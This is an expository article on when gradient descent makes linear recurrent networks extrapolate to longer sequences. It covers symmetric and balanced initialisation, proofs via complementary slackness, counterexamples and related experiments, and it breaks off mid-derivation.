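# When gradient descent extrapolates in linear networks: symmetric and balanced initialisation

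## Linear networks, implicit bias and what extrapolation means

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training searches for weights that make a loss small, where the loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels in the training data. Gradient descent is the standard way to search. It starts from some initial weights W, computes the gradient of the loss, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats:

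W(t+1) = W(t) − η ∇L(W(t)),

where η is the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a continuous curve that obeys dW/dt = −∇L(W). Theorists call this limit gradient flow and often prove their results for it first, because the tools of differential equations apply.

Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples. Many weight settings of such an overparameterised network fit its training data exactly. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) note in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that this holds even for random labels. Most of these perfect fits do badly on new data, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), yet gradient-based training tends to end at one that does well. Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to pick certain solutions among the many that fit equally well.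 This preference comes from the algorithm and its initial weights, not from any term in the loss.

Even with two weights, the starting point can determine what a trained linear model predicts on a new input. Let the output be w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, and let the training set hold one example, the input (1, 2) with label 2. Every pair with w_1 + 2w_2 = 2 fits, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). On the new input (1, 0), these three pairs give 2, 0 and 0.4. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so a run from (0, 0) moves along that direction and ends at (0.4, 0.8). A run from (2, 0) stays there because those weights already fit the example.

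### A linear function with non-linear training

A feed-forward linear network multiplies its input by a sequence of weight matrices, f(x) = W_h ⋯ W_2 W_1 x, without the activation functions that make ordinary networks nonlinear. The product W_h ⋯ W_1 is itself one matrix, so a deep linear network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't.

Depth does change the training. In the two-weight example, suppose we replace each w_i by u_i², which amounts to two layers with the same diagonal weights, and start at u = (0.01, 0.01). Because the second input entry is twice the first, gradient flow makes log u_2 grow exactly twice as fast as log u_1. Training now ends near w = (0.010, 0.995), close to the sparse solution (0, 1), even though the data and the loss are unchanged and (0.4, 0.8) still fits the data perfectly. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut study this effect for any number of diagonal layers,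 extending earlier analysis of gradient flow from small starts to gradient descent with finite steps.

Theorists study linear networks because they share some of the difficulties of non-linear networks but are still mathematically manageable. Wendin and Altafini (2025) note in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that networks without activation functions still have a non-convex loss, overparameterisation and non-linear training dynamics. Yet in some cases gradient flow has an exact solution. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, trace the first such solution to Fukumizu in 1998. Linear networks are still unrealistic, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut call such simplified models toys, far from what practitioners train.

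Perfect fits can have different weights and still compute the same function. In a two-layer network, replacing W_1 by PW_1 and W_2 by W_2P⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the product unchanged, so there are infinitely many perfect fits and none is isolated. In the setting of Wendin and Altafini, however, the data are plentiful enough to fix the product W_h ⋯ W_1, so all these fits make the same predictions and it doesn't matter which one training reaches. Implicit bias matters for predictions when the data leave the function itself undetermined, as the single example above did. In recurrent networks this can happen even with unlimited data.

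### The linear recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state from step to step. In the linear version the state s_t is a vector of d numbers that starts at s_0 = 0, and

s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t,  y_t = C s_t.

Here x_t is the input and y_t the output at step t, both single numbers. The learned weights are the d × d matrix A, the column vector B and the row vector C. Control engineers call this model a linear dynamical system or linear state space model.

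Unrolling the recursion shows what the network computes. The first state is Bx_1, the second is ABx_1 + Bx_2, the third is A²Bx_1 + ABx_2 + Bx_3. After k steps the output is

y_k = CB x_k + CAB x_(k−1) + CA²B x_(k−2) + … + CA^(k−1)B x_1.

Each input enters with a coefficient that depends only on its lag, the number of steps j by which it precedes the output. The coefficients CB, CAB, CA²B and so on are called the impulse response because the network outputs them when the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. They determine the output for input sequences of any length. With d = 1 and A = 0.5, for instance, the coefficient halves with each extra step of lag, so the output is a weighted sum in which each input counts half as much as the one after it.

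The impulse response does not determine the weights. For any invertible matrix T, the triple (T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B, CT) has the same impulse response as (A, B, C), because each T cancels with its inverse. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, find that the weights can vary in the same way in a continuous-time version of the model, which they use as a tractable stand-in for learning in biological networks. Noise in the state removes part of this freedom in their model, because some directions of the state are noisier than others. The networks considered from here on have no such noise.

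### The loss over sequences of length k

Suppose a second linear recurrent network, the teacher, produces the labels, with weights Â, B̂, Ĉ and state dimension d*. The network being trained is the student. It is trained on sequences of length k, and the loss compares only its final output with the teacher's. Theorists usually study the population loss, the expected squared error over the input distribution, so that the analysis doesn't depend on the number of training sequences.

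Assume that the inputs have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated across time steps. Write e_j = CA^jB − ĈÂ^jB̂ for the gap between the two impulse responses at lag j. The student's error on one sequence is then

e_0 x_k + e_1 x_(k−1) + … + e_(k−1) x_1.

Squaring it produces products of the form e_i e_j x_(k−i) x_(k−j). For i ≠ j the expected value of the product of inputs is zero, and for i = j it is one. Only the squares remain:

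L(A, B, C) = e_0² + e_1² + … + e_(k−1)².

Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) derive the loss in this form in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Networks*. Some papers multiply it by ½, which doesn't change where the minima are. Vastola and Rajan derive the continuous analogue for white-noise input, where the task part of their loss is the integrated squared difference between the network's filter and the target's.

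Training on sequences of length k thus amounts to matching the first k numbers of the impulse response, lags 0 to k − 1. Later lags do not appear in the loss. If the inputs are correlated, the loss becomes a weighted quadratic form in the same k gaps, and as long as the covariance matrix is invertible, it is still zero only when all the gaps are zero. Correlation therefore leaves the set of perfect fits unchanged, though it alters the path of training.

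A student generalises if it is accurate on new sequences of the training length k, which zero population loss guarantees. It extrapolates if it agrees with the teacher on sequences of every length, which requires e_j = 0 at every lag. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues also define a graded version, in which the student ε-extrapolates with horizon q if the gaps at lags 0 to q − 1 are all at most ε in size. The loss formula shows that a student with zero loss at length k has an expected squared error of e_k² + … + e_(m−1)² on sequences of a longer length m. Classical statistical learning theory cannot bound this sum, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and here the test sequences are longer.

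### Long training sequences force extrapolation

The simplest case is a target without memory, whose label is y = w* x_k with w* ≠ 0. Its impulse response is w*, 0, 0, 0, …. A perfect fit at length k means that CB = w* and that CAB, CA²B, …, CA^(k−1)B are all zero. Setting A = 0 in the student achieves this, but a perfect fit does not require it.

If k is greater than the student's state dimension d, every perfect fit extrapolates. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, prove this with the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, by which every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic polynomial. For a d × d matrix A there are numbers ρ_0, …, ρ_(d−1) with

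A^d = −(ρ_(d−1) A^(d−1) + … + ρ_1 A + ρ_0 I).

Multiply both sides by A, then by C on the left and B on the right:

CA^(d+1)B = −(ρ_(d−1) CA^dB + … + ρ_1 CA²B + ρ_0 CAB).

The right-hand side involves lags 1 to d. Since k > d, training covers all of these lags, and the response is zero at each of them under a perfect fit. So the response at lag d + 1 is zero as well. Multiplying by A again expresses lag d + 2 through lags 2 to d + 1, which are now all zero, and the same argument applies to every later lag. The argument doesn't depend on gradient descent, so any perfect fit extrapolates, whatever method finds it.

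The multiplication by A keeps CB out of the formula, and CB equals w*, not zero. Leaving that step out shows what happens at the boundary k = d. A perfect fit then guarantees zeros at lags 1 to d − 1 only, and the identity reduces to

CA^dB = −ρ_0 w*.

ρ_0 equals the determinant of A up to sign. So when k = d, a perfect fit extrapolates if A is singular and fails at lag d if A is invertible. Adding one time step to the training sequences would rule out the invertible matrices.

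### Perfect fits that fail later

For k ≤ d, the same paper by Cohen-Karlik and colleagues gives a network that fits the training data but fails to extrapolate. Let A be the cyclic shift, which moves each entry of the state down one place and returns the last entry to the top. Let B be the column (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ and C the row (w*, 0, …, 0). An input enters at the first place of the state, and the output depends only on that place. The input then moves down and contributes nothing until, after d steps, it returns to the first place and contributes again with full weight.

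When d = 4 and k = 3, repeatedly multiplying B = (1, 0, 0, 0)ᵀ by A gives (0, 1, 0, 0)ᵀ, (0, 0, 1, 0)ᵀ, (0, 0, 0, 1)ᵀ and then (1, 0, 0, 0)ᵀ again. The impulse response is therefore w*, 0, 0, 0, w*, 0, 0, 0, w* and so on. Training at length 3 covers only lags 0, 1 and 2, where the match is exact, so the loss is zero. With w* = 2 and the input 4, 1, 5, the network correctly outputs 10. With the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is still 10, but the network outputs 2 × (5 + 3) = 16 because it also responds to the input at lag 4. Sequences of length 101 have 25 of these extra nonzero lags (4, 8, ..., 100), so the expected squared error is 25 (w*)², or 100.

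Extrapolation can be much worse than a periodic echo. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues show that when d > k, a student can match any teacher on the first k lags and be wrong by any amount afterwards. They use a diagonal A with distinct entries λ_1, …, λ_d. The response at lag j is then g_1 λ_1^j + … + g_d λ_d^j, where g_i is the product of the i-th entries of B and C. The first d values of the response depend on g_1, …, g_d through a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible when the λ_i differ, so we can choose those d values freely and solve for the g_i.

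For example, with d = 4, k = 3 and w* = 1, A can be the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1, −1 and 2, B a column of ones, and C = (4, −3, −1, 1). The entries of C add up to 1, and the responses at lags 1 and 2 are −3 + 1 + 2 = 0 and −3 − 1 + 4 = 0. At lag 3 the response is −3 + 1 + 8 = 6, and it roughly doubles with every step after that.

| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
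| Target without memory, w* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclic shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 30 |

All three rows agree on the lags that training at k = 3 covers. More sequences of length 3 would not help tell them apart, since the population loss already corresponds to unlimited data. If gradient descent extrapolates in this regime, it must be because of its implicit bias.

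### Why a guarantee must restrict the start

Such a bias cannot operate from every starting point. The gradient of e_j² is 2e_j times the gradient of e_j, so the whole gradient vanishes at a perfect fit, where every e_j in the loss is zero. Gradient descent that starts at the cyclic-shift network therefore stays there, with zero loss but a wrong answer on every sequence long enough to expose the error. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues conclude in both papers that a proof of extrapolation has to assume something about the initial weights.

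A random start can fail in the same way as the cyclic shift. Changes of basis turn the shift into a continuum of equally bad fits, and, more seriously, starts near it fail too. The loss is a polynomial in the weights, so an inequality due to Łojasiewicz implies that gradient flow from a point close enough to a perfect fit ends at a perfect fit nearby. In the example with d = 4, the response at lag 4 is still close to w* at that nearby fit. A region of starting weights with positive volume therefore leads to failure. This means that when k ≤ d, extrapolation cannot be proved even for "almost every" start, and the assumption has to single out a particular kind of start.

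Restricting the initialisation does not by itself show that training reaches a perfect fit. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many theorems on implicit bias assume convergence, for example of the loss to zero. An extrapolation theorem with this assumption guarantees that the solution extrapolates if training reaches zero loss, but it does not cover runs that stall or diverge.

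### Symmetric and balanced starts

For recurrent networks, Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues use a symmetric initialisation, in which A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues call a recurrent network balanced if B = Cᵀ. They impose the symmetry of A separately, by storing only the d(d+1)/2 entries on and above its diagonal, so A cannot become asymmetric during training. The two initialisations have the same form, but under the first, A stays symmetric only if training preserves its symmetry.

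Neither half of the condition is enough alone, as the two failures with w* = 1 show. The cyclic-shift network has B = Cᵀ but its A is not symmetric, while the diagonal network has a symmetric A but B ≠ Cᵀ. When both halves hold, an orthogonal change of basis makes A diagonal and keeps B = Cᵀ. The products g_i then become squares b_i², which cannot be negative, whereas the diagonal counterexample needed products of −3 and −1. The extrapolation theorems for recurrent networks depend on this sign restriction. However, B = Cᵀ also means that CB = BᵀB is never negative, so a memoryless target with w* < 0 requires B = −Cᵀ instead.

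In feed-forward linear networks, balance is a relation between neighbouring layers:

W_(l+1)ᵀ W_(l+1) = W_l W_lᵀ.

In a balanced network, neighbouring layers share their non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions), and those directions line up. For two layers with one weight each, the balance condition is w_2² = w_1². If the target is f(x) = x, every point on the curve w_1 w_2 = 1 fits perfectly, but only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are balanced. In the diagonal networks of Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, the layers are identical at a balanced start, and gradient descent keeps them identical. For general layers, gradient flow conserves the difference between the two sides of the balance condition, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced.

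The recurrent and feed-forward definitions are closely related. If we treat B as the first layer and C as the second, the feed-forward condition becomes CᵀC = BBᵀ, which holds exactly when B = Cᵀ or B = −Cᵀ. The similarity does not extend to the matrix A, which a recurrent network uses once at lag 1, twice at lag 2 and so on. The recurrent network's loss therefore behaves like a sum of losses for several feed-forward networks of different depths that share weights, so results for feed-forward networks do not automatically apply to recurrent ones.

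Control theory uses "balanced realisation" in another sense, to mean a choice of state coordinates in which two matrices, the controllability and observability Gramians, are equal and diagonal. The controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction shows up in the output. If A is stable, the conditions A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ make the two Gramians equal but not necessarily diagonal.

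Ordinary starting weights satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Yarotsky and colleagues note that the commonly used random Gaussian weights are not balanced, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds no reason to expect balance in standard networks under practical initialisation. Very small weights come closer in one respect, because both sides of the feed-forward equation, and therefore their difference, are close to zero.

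## A target without memory: symmetric weights in a linear recurrent network

When the target has no memory, gradient descent from a symmetric initialisation cannot converge to a solution that fits the training data perfectly but fails on longer sequences. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove this in Theorem 6.1 of their paper on temporal extrapolation. To their knowledge, it was the first formal evidence, outside the limit of extremely wide networks, that gradient descent favours recurrent networks that extrapolate.

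The label is again y = w* x_k, so the loss over sequences of length k is

L(A, B, C) = (CB − w*)² + (CAB)² + (CA²B)² + … + (CA^(k−1)B)².

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The student's state dimension d is at least k.
- The training length k is greater than 2.
- The target weight w* is positive.
- Training starts from weights with A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ.
- Gradient descent converges to weights with zero loss.

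It follows that CB = w* and CA^jB = 0 for every j ≥ 1, so the student agrees with the target on sequences of every length. The initial A can be arbitrarily large. For example, it can be the identity matrix, which makes the state keep everything it has received. This is far from A = 0, the obvious solution for a target without memory.

The proof does not use the assumption d ≥ k. The theorem is needed only in this case, because the Cayley–Hamilton argument already proves that every perfect fit extrapolates when k > d.

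### Training keeps the weights symmetric

The proof has two steps, and the first is to show that a symmetric start stays symmetric. Write e_0 = CB − w* and e_i = CA^iB for i ≥ 1. Up to a common factor of 2, the gradients of the loss are

∂L/∂B: e_0 Cᵀ + e_1 AᵀCᵀ + e_2 (Aᵀ)²Cᵀ + …

∂L/∂C: e_0 Bᵀ + e_1 BᵀAᵀ + e_2 Bᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

∂L/∂A: e_1 CᵀBᵀ + e_2 (CᵀBᵀAᵀ + AᵀCᵀBᵀ) + …

Suppose that A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ at some step of training. The gradient for B is then e_0 B + e_1 AB + e_2 A²B + …, and the gradient for C is its transpose, so B and Cᵀ receive the same update and remain equal. In the gradient for A, the term with e_1 becomes BBᵀ, which is symmetric. The term with e_2 becomes BBᵀA + ABBᵀ, which is symmetric because each summand is the transpose of the other. The terms for longer lags are symmetric for the same reason. The update therefore subtracts a multiple of a symmetric matrix from A, so A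 remains symmetric. By induction, both equalities hold at every later step. This holds for gradient descent with steps of any size, not only for gradient flow.

A shorter explanation avoids computing gradients. CA^jB is a single number, so it equals its transpose, Bᵀ(Aᵀ)^jCᵀ. Replacing (A, B, C) by (Aᵀ, Cᵀ, Bᵀ) therefore leaves the impulse response and the loss unchanged. This swap is a reflection of weight space, and the symmetric weights are the points it leaves unchanged. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that for any loss with a reflection symmetry, the gradient at such a point has no component pointing out of the set of these points. Gradient descent that starts with symmetric weights therefore keeps them symmetric. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, extend this result to smooth transformations that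 need not be reflections.

Ziyin's result also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. It applies here because the swap doesn't change the error on any single sequence, since that error depends on the weights only through the impulse response. The first step of the proof therefore doesn't need unlimited data.

### A perfect fit forgets each input after one step

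The second step of the proof uses only the zero at lag 2. Since k > 2, training covers this lag, and a perfect fit has CA²B = 0. Because A is symmetric, we can write A = VDVᵀ, where V is orthogonal and D is diagonal with the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d. Let u = VᵀB, so that u_i measures how strongly an input drives the i-th eigenvector of A. Since C = Bᵀ,

CA²B = uᵀD²u = u_1²λ_1² + … + u_d²λ_d² = 0.

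No term in this sum is negative, so each must be zero, which means u_iλ_i = 0 for every i. The response at any lag j ≥ 1 is

CA^jB = u_1²λ_1^j + … + u_d²λ_d^j,

and every term contains the product u_iλ_i, so the whole sum is zero. This completes the proof.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues call the condition u_iλ_i = 0 complementary slackness, after a condition of the same form in constrained optimisation. For each eigenvector of A, either the input has no component along it, or A sets that component to zero at the next step.

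We can also put the argument in terms of lengths. With symmetric weights, CA²B = BᵀAᵀAB, the squared length of the vector AB. If it is zero, then AB = 0, and so AᵏB = 0 for every k ≥ 1. An input x_t enters the state as Bx_t, and one step later its contribution is ABx_t = 0. The cyclic shift also has CA²B = 0 when d is at least 3, but its A is not symmetric, so CA²B is not the squared length of AB, and the input keeps circulating.

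A does not have to be zero. Take w* = 1, d = k = 3, B = Cᵀ = (1, 0, 0) and A = diag(0, 0.9, 0). The impulse response is 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which matches the target. The eigenvalue 0.9 would give the network a fairly long memory, but no input reaches the second coordinate of the state. Since BᵀB = w* > 0, at least one u_i is non-zero, and the corresponding eigenvalue must be zero. One zero eigenvalue is enough for any d, and the other d − 1 can take any value.

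Gradient flow can reach this solution from a start that doesn't fit the data. Begin at A = diag(0.5, 0.9, 0) and B = Cᵀ = (0.1, 0, 0). Only the first place of the state ever receives input, so all gradients outside it are zero. Write a for the first diagonal entry of A and b for the first entry of B. Leaving out the common factor of 2 again, the flow reduces to

db/dt = b(1 − b² − a²b² − a⁴b²),  da/dt = −ab⁴(1 + 2a²).

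During training, the entry b grows to 1, and the entry a shrinks to 0, which removes the memory that affected the loss. The rest of A, including the entry 0.9, does not change.

### Why two time steps are not enough

With k = 2, training covers only lags 0 and 1, and the response at lag 1 is u_1²λ_1 + … + u_d²λ_d. The eigenvalues are not squared, so positive and negative ones can cancel. For example, if A = diag(1, −1) and B = Cᵀ = √(w*/2) (1, 1), then CB = w*/2 + w*/2 = w* and CAB = w*/2 − w*/2 = 0, which is a perfect fit at length 2. But A² is the identity matrix, so the response is w* at every even lag.

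Training can also reach this solution from A = diag(1, −1) and B = Cᵀ = b(1, 1), with b small and positive. The response at lag 1 is zero from the beginning, so the gradient with respect to A is zero and A never changes. B grows until 2b² = w*, and training ends at the bad fit. If we add a third state coordinate that has no effect and train at k = 3, the lag-2 term enters the loss and pushes the two eigenvalues ±a towards zero. Because the gradient is proportional to a³, a shrinks only like 1/√t.

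We can see why the threshold lies at 3 through a probabilistic interpretation that Cohen-Karlik and colleagues use in their follow-up on targets with memory. At a perfect fit, the values u_i²/w* are non-negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities attached to the eigenvalues λ_i. Divided by w*, the response at lag 1 is the mean of this distribution and the response at lag 2 is its mean square. Training at k = 2 sets the mean to zero, which still allows eigenvalues of 1 and −1 with probability 1/2 each. Training at k = 3 also sets the mean square to zero, which forces all the probability onto the eigenvalue 0.

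### The sign of the target

When B = Cᵀ, CB cannot be negative, so if w* < 0, the loss is always at least (w*)² and the network cannot fit the data. Gradient flow then shrinks B to zero, and the network ends up predicting 0 for every input.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues solve this by starting from B = −Cᵀ. The same proof then works with the signs reversed. CA²B is minus the squared length of AB, so it is zero only if AB is zero. This approach requires knowing the sign of w* before choosing the initial weights. For a target without memory, that sign is easy to find because it matches the sign of the correlation between the last input and the label.

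For a network with several inputs and outputs, B and C become matrices and the target is y = W* x_k, with x_k a vector and W* a matrix. Setting B = Cᵀ requires as many outputs as inputs. The gradients for B and C contain the terms Cᵀ(CB − W*) and (CB − W*)Bᵀ, which are transposes of each other at a symmetric start only if W* is symmetric. W* must also have no negative eigenvalues, because it has to equal BᵀB. Non-negative entries don't guarantee this. For example, a target that swaps two inputs has the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so no network with B = Cᵀ can fit it. If W* meets these conditions, the same proof works, because the diagonal entries of CA²B are the squared lengths of the columns of AB, so a perfect fit again forces AB = 0.

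These conditions are much more restrictive than w* > 0. With one input and one output, choosing between B = Cᵀ and B = −Cᵀ covers every non-zero target, but neither choice can fit W* = diag(2, −1) when there are two inputs and two outputs. If W* is not symmetric, the proof fails at its first step.

### Convergence and data

The theorem assumes that training converges to zero loss, which doesn't always happen. If training starts from B = 0 and C = 0, which is a symmetric initialisation, all the gradients are zero and the parameters never change. Too large a step size can also make training diverge. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues mention earlier work by Hardt, Ma and Recht (2016), which proves, in its own setting, that gradient descent converges to a system whose impulse response is approximately correct up to time k. However, that result gives no guarantee beyond lag k − 1.

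The theorem also assumes unlimited training data, but for this target k linearly independent training sequences with exact labels would be enough. The error on a sequence is the sum of the k gaps e_0, …, e_(k−1), weighted by the inputs, so if the error is zero on k linearly independent sequences, every gap is zero.

With less varied data, the guarantee can fail. Suppose k = 3 and every training sequence has the form (0, 0, x). The output is then CB x, so A doesn't affect the loss and its gradient is zero. If training starts from A = I and a small non-zero B = Cᵀ, it reaches CB = w* and stops with A still equal to the identity. The loss is zero, yet the network gives every past input weight w*. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (2024) notes that the later theorem for targets with memory also assumes an infinite training set.

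### Stopping before the loss reaches zero

Real training runs stop at a small loss, not at zero, and a small loss is a much weaker guarantee. In Lemma 6.3, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues show that symmetric weights can have an arbitrarily small loss and still fail to extrapolate. Their example for k = 3 and d = 4 is

A = diag(0, 0, 0, 2),  B = Cᵀ = (√w*, 0, 0, √δ),

where δ is a small positive number. The response is w* + δ at lag 0 and 2^j δ at every later lag j. The loss at length 3 is therefore δ² + 4δ² + 16δ² = 21δ².

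For w* = 1 and δ = 0.01, the loss is 0.0021, compared with 1 for a network that always predicts 0. After lag 0, the response doubles at each lag, from 0.02 at lag 1 to 1.28 at lag 7, which exceeds the target's coefficient of 1. On sequences of length m, the expected squared error is δ²(4^m − 1)/3.

The leak into the fourth coordinate of the state is harmful only because the eigenvalue there is 2, which makes the unwanted response grow over time. With an eigenvalue of 0.9 and the same δ, the response would fade.

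| Sequence length | Expected squared error, eigenvalue 0.9 | Expected squared error, eigenvalue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (training) | 0.00025 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.00034 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.00046 | 35 |
| 15 | 0.00050 | 35,791 |

This contrast holds for all symmetric weights. Let ρ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. For j ≥ 2, each term u_i²λ_i^j is at most ρ^(j−2) times u_i²λ_i² in size, so

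|CA^jB| ≤ ρ^(j−2) CA²B ≤ ρ^(j−2) √L.

If no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, every later response is at most √L and each extra time step adds at most L to the expected squared error, so stopping early does fairly little harm. If an eigenvalue does exceed 1 in absolute value and its u_i is nonzero, the error eventually grows without limit, however small the loss. In the example of Lemma 6.3, the first of the two inequalities is an equality, so the unwanted response grows as fast as possible for the given ρ.

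The lemma only establishes that such weights exist. The example is not a stationary point of gradient descent, and Cohen-Karlik and colleagues do not show a training run that passes through it. The risk is still plausible when the starting A is large. The gradient for an eigenvalue λ_i contains the factor u_i², so training hardly changes an eigenvalue once very little of the input reaches its eigenvector. An eigenvalue of 2 in the starting matrix can therefore remain at the end of training. The theorem permits such a start because the leak is exactly zero at zero loss. If training stops before then, it is safer to begin with eigenvalues below 1, or at least to inspect them afterwards.

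In their follow-up, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that for every tolerance ε and every horizon q, there is a loss threshold below which the student's responses at lags 0 to q − 1 are all within ε of the teacher's. They assume that the teacher is stable, that its output is not always zero, and that the student's weights stay bounded during training. A target without memory fits this setting as a teacher with one state and Â = 0. The horizon is fixed in advance, so the result is compatible with Lemma 6.3, where the error becomes large only at later lags.

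The loss threshold in their proof is of order ε^(4(q−1)) for a one-state teacher. Ignoring constants, that is 10⁻³⁶ for ε = 0.1 and q = 10, far lower than a training run could reach. For a target without memory, the bound with ρ allows a much larger loss. With ρ = 2, a loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ is enough for the same tolerance and horizon.

### The experiments of 2022

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues tested extrapolation under conditions closer to ordinary practice than those of their theorem. They trained models with state dimension d = 30 on sequences of length k = 5 from a target without memory, then measured the mean squared error on sequences of up to 15 steps. They tested the linear network and two non-linear recurrent architectures, long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent units (GRU), which use learned gates to control the flow of information through the state. The initial weights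 came from the Xavier scheme, a common random initialisation, and were not symmetric. They trained at a learning rate of 0.001 using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They used many training sequences so that errors on longer sequences would not reflect a shortage of data.

All three architectures extrapolated. To show that they could have failed to do so, the researchers trained a second version of each model on what they called adversarial data, which combined the same correct labels at length 5 with deliberately wrong targets for later time steps. These versions fitted the length-5 sequences and failed on longer ones. Each architecture could therefore represent a solution that fits at length 5 without extrapolating, but ordinary training did not end at one. This control matters most for the LSTM and the GRU, because the cyclic shift and the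 diagonal counterexample are linear networks and provide little evidence about gated ones. The researchers found the same result for a target with a three-dimensional state.

For the linear network, though, passing a test up to length 15 does not show that it extrapolates to longer sequences. A cyclic shift with d = 30 would pass perfectly, because it first repeats its input at lag 30. Testing on sequences of length 31 would have been enough, because by the Cayley–Hamilton argument, a linear network of this size with zero response at lags 1 to 30 has zero response at every later lag. There is no such cut-off for the LSTM and the GRU.

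For the linear network, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also plotted the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the trained A next to the projections of the input and output weights onto its eigenvectors. A itself was far from zero, but where an eigenvalue was clearly non-zero, the projection was close to zero, as complementary slackness requires. This alignment limits the response at every lag, including those beyond length 15. A cyclic shift would look quite different, because all its eigenvalues have absolute value 1 and its input drives every eigenvector equally.

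These runs started from non-symmetric weights and did not use plain gradient descent, so they do not test the theorem. They suggest that its conclusion can hold even when its assumptions are not met. Part of the reason may be that the weights can become approximately symmetric during training, as they did from a non-symmetric start in a separate run with plain gradient descent.

### Later recurrent models

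Extrapolation has been less dependable in large recurrent language models. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) studied Mamba, Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, whose update rules resemble that of the linear recurrent network except that A, B and C can change with the input at each step. The published Mamba models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, often predicted text much worse beyond that length. The failing models depended too heavily on the earliest tokens, which resembles an impulse response that is wrong at long lags.

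In one of their experiments, a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters extrapolated at first and began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard scaling rule recommends for its size. In the linear theory, by contrast, a lower loss can only tighten the bound on later lags for a given ρ. The theorem does not apply to these models, because they have no fixed impulse response and the text they learn from is a target with a great deal of memory. But their behaviour is evidence against the assumption that gradient descent alone will generally make models extrapolate to longer sequences.

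Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the failure to states that the model never reaches in training, because every training sequence starts from the zero state and ends early. They propose varying the starting state, for instance by using the final state of another sequence or random noise. After 500 additional training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens worked at 128,000.

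With a memoryless target, random starting states would make the symmetric initialisation unnecessary. A starting state s_0 adds CA^k s_0 to the output after k steps, while the correct label is still w* x_k. If s_0 is random noise that covers all directions of the state and is independent of the inputs, zero loss requires CA^k = 0. Then CA^jB = 0 for every j ≥ k, and zero loss already makes the response correct at earlier lags. Every perfect fit therefore extrapolates, whatever the starting weights and however short the training sequences. This works because the label doesn't depend on anything before the sequence began, as it would if the target had memory.

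## Targets with memory: balanced weights and the moment problem

When the target has memory, a student cannot extrapolate simply by letting its response vanish. It has to reproduce the teacher's responses at lags that the training loss does not contain. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 of their follow-up paper that a balanced student does this if the training sequences are more than twice as long as the teacher's state dimension. The theorem has five assumptions:

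- The student's matrix A is symmetric throughout training.
- The teacher is balanced too, so Â is symmetric and B̂ = Ĉᵀ.
- The dimensions satisfy d > k > 2d*.
- Training follows gradient flow on the population loss, from a start with B = Cᵀ.
- Gradient flow converges to weights with zero loss.

It follows that CA^jB = ĈÂ^jB̂ at every lag j.

With balanced weights, the required sequence length does not depend on the size of the student. For a teacher with 5 states, sequences of length 11 are enough, whether the student has 40 states or 4,000. Without balance, we can apply the Cayley–Hamilton theorem to both A and Â, which shows that the gaps e_j obey a linear recurrence of order d + d*. Every perfect fit therefore extrapolates once k reaches d + d*, but this length depends on the student's size, and for a student with 40 states it is 45.

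The argument that training preserves balance for a memoryless target does not depend on the teacher, so it also applies here. The limit of a balanced run is balanced too. We still need to prove that every balanced student with zero loss extrapolates, which is a statement about the final weights alone.

### The impulse response as a list of moments

In coordinates where A is diagonal with entries λ_i and B has entries b_i, the response at lag j is again

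CA^jB = b_1²λ_1^j + … + b_d²λ_d^j.

Assume that ĈB̂ = 1. Any other positive value only rescales all the responses, and if ĈB̂ = 0, then B̂ = 0 and both networks always output zero. A perfect fit has CB = 1, so we can again treat the numbers p_i = b_i² as probabilities. Let Z be a random variable that takes the value λ_i with probability p_i. Then

CA^jB = E[Z^j],

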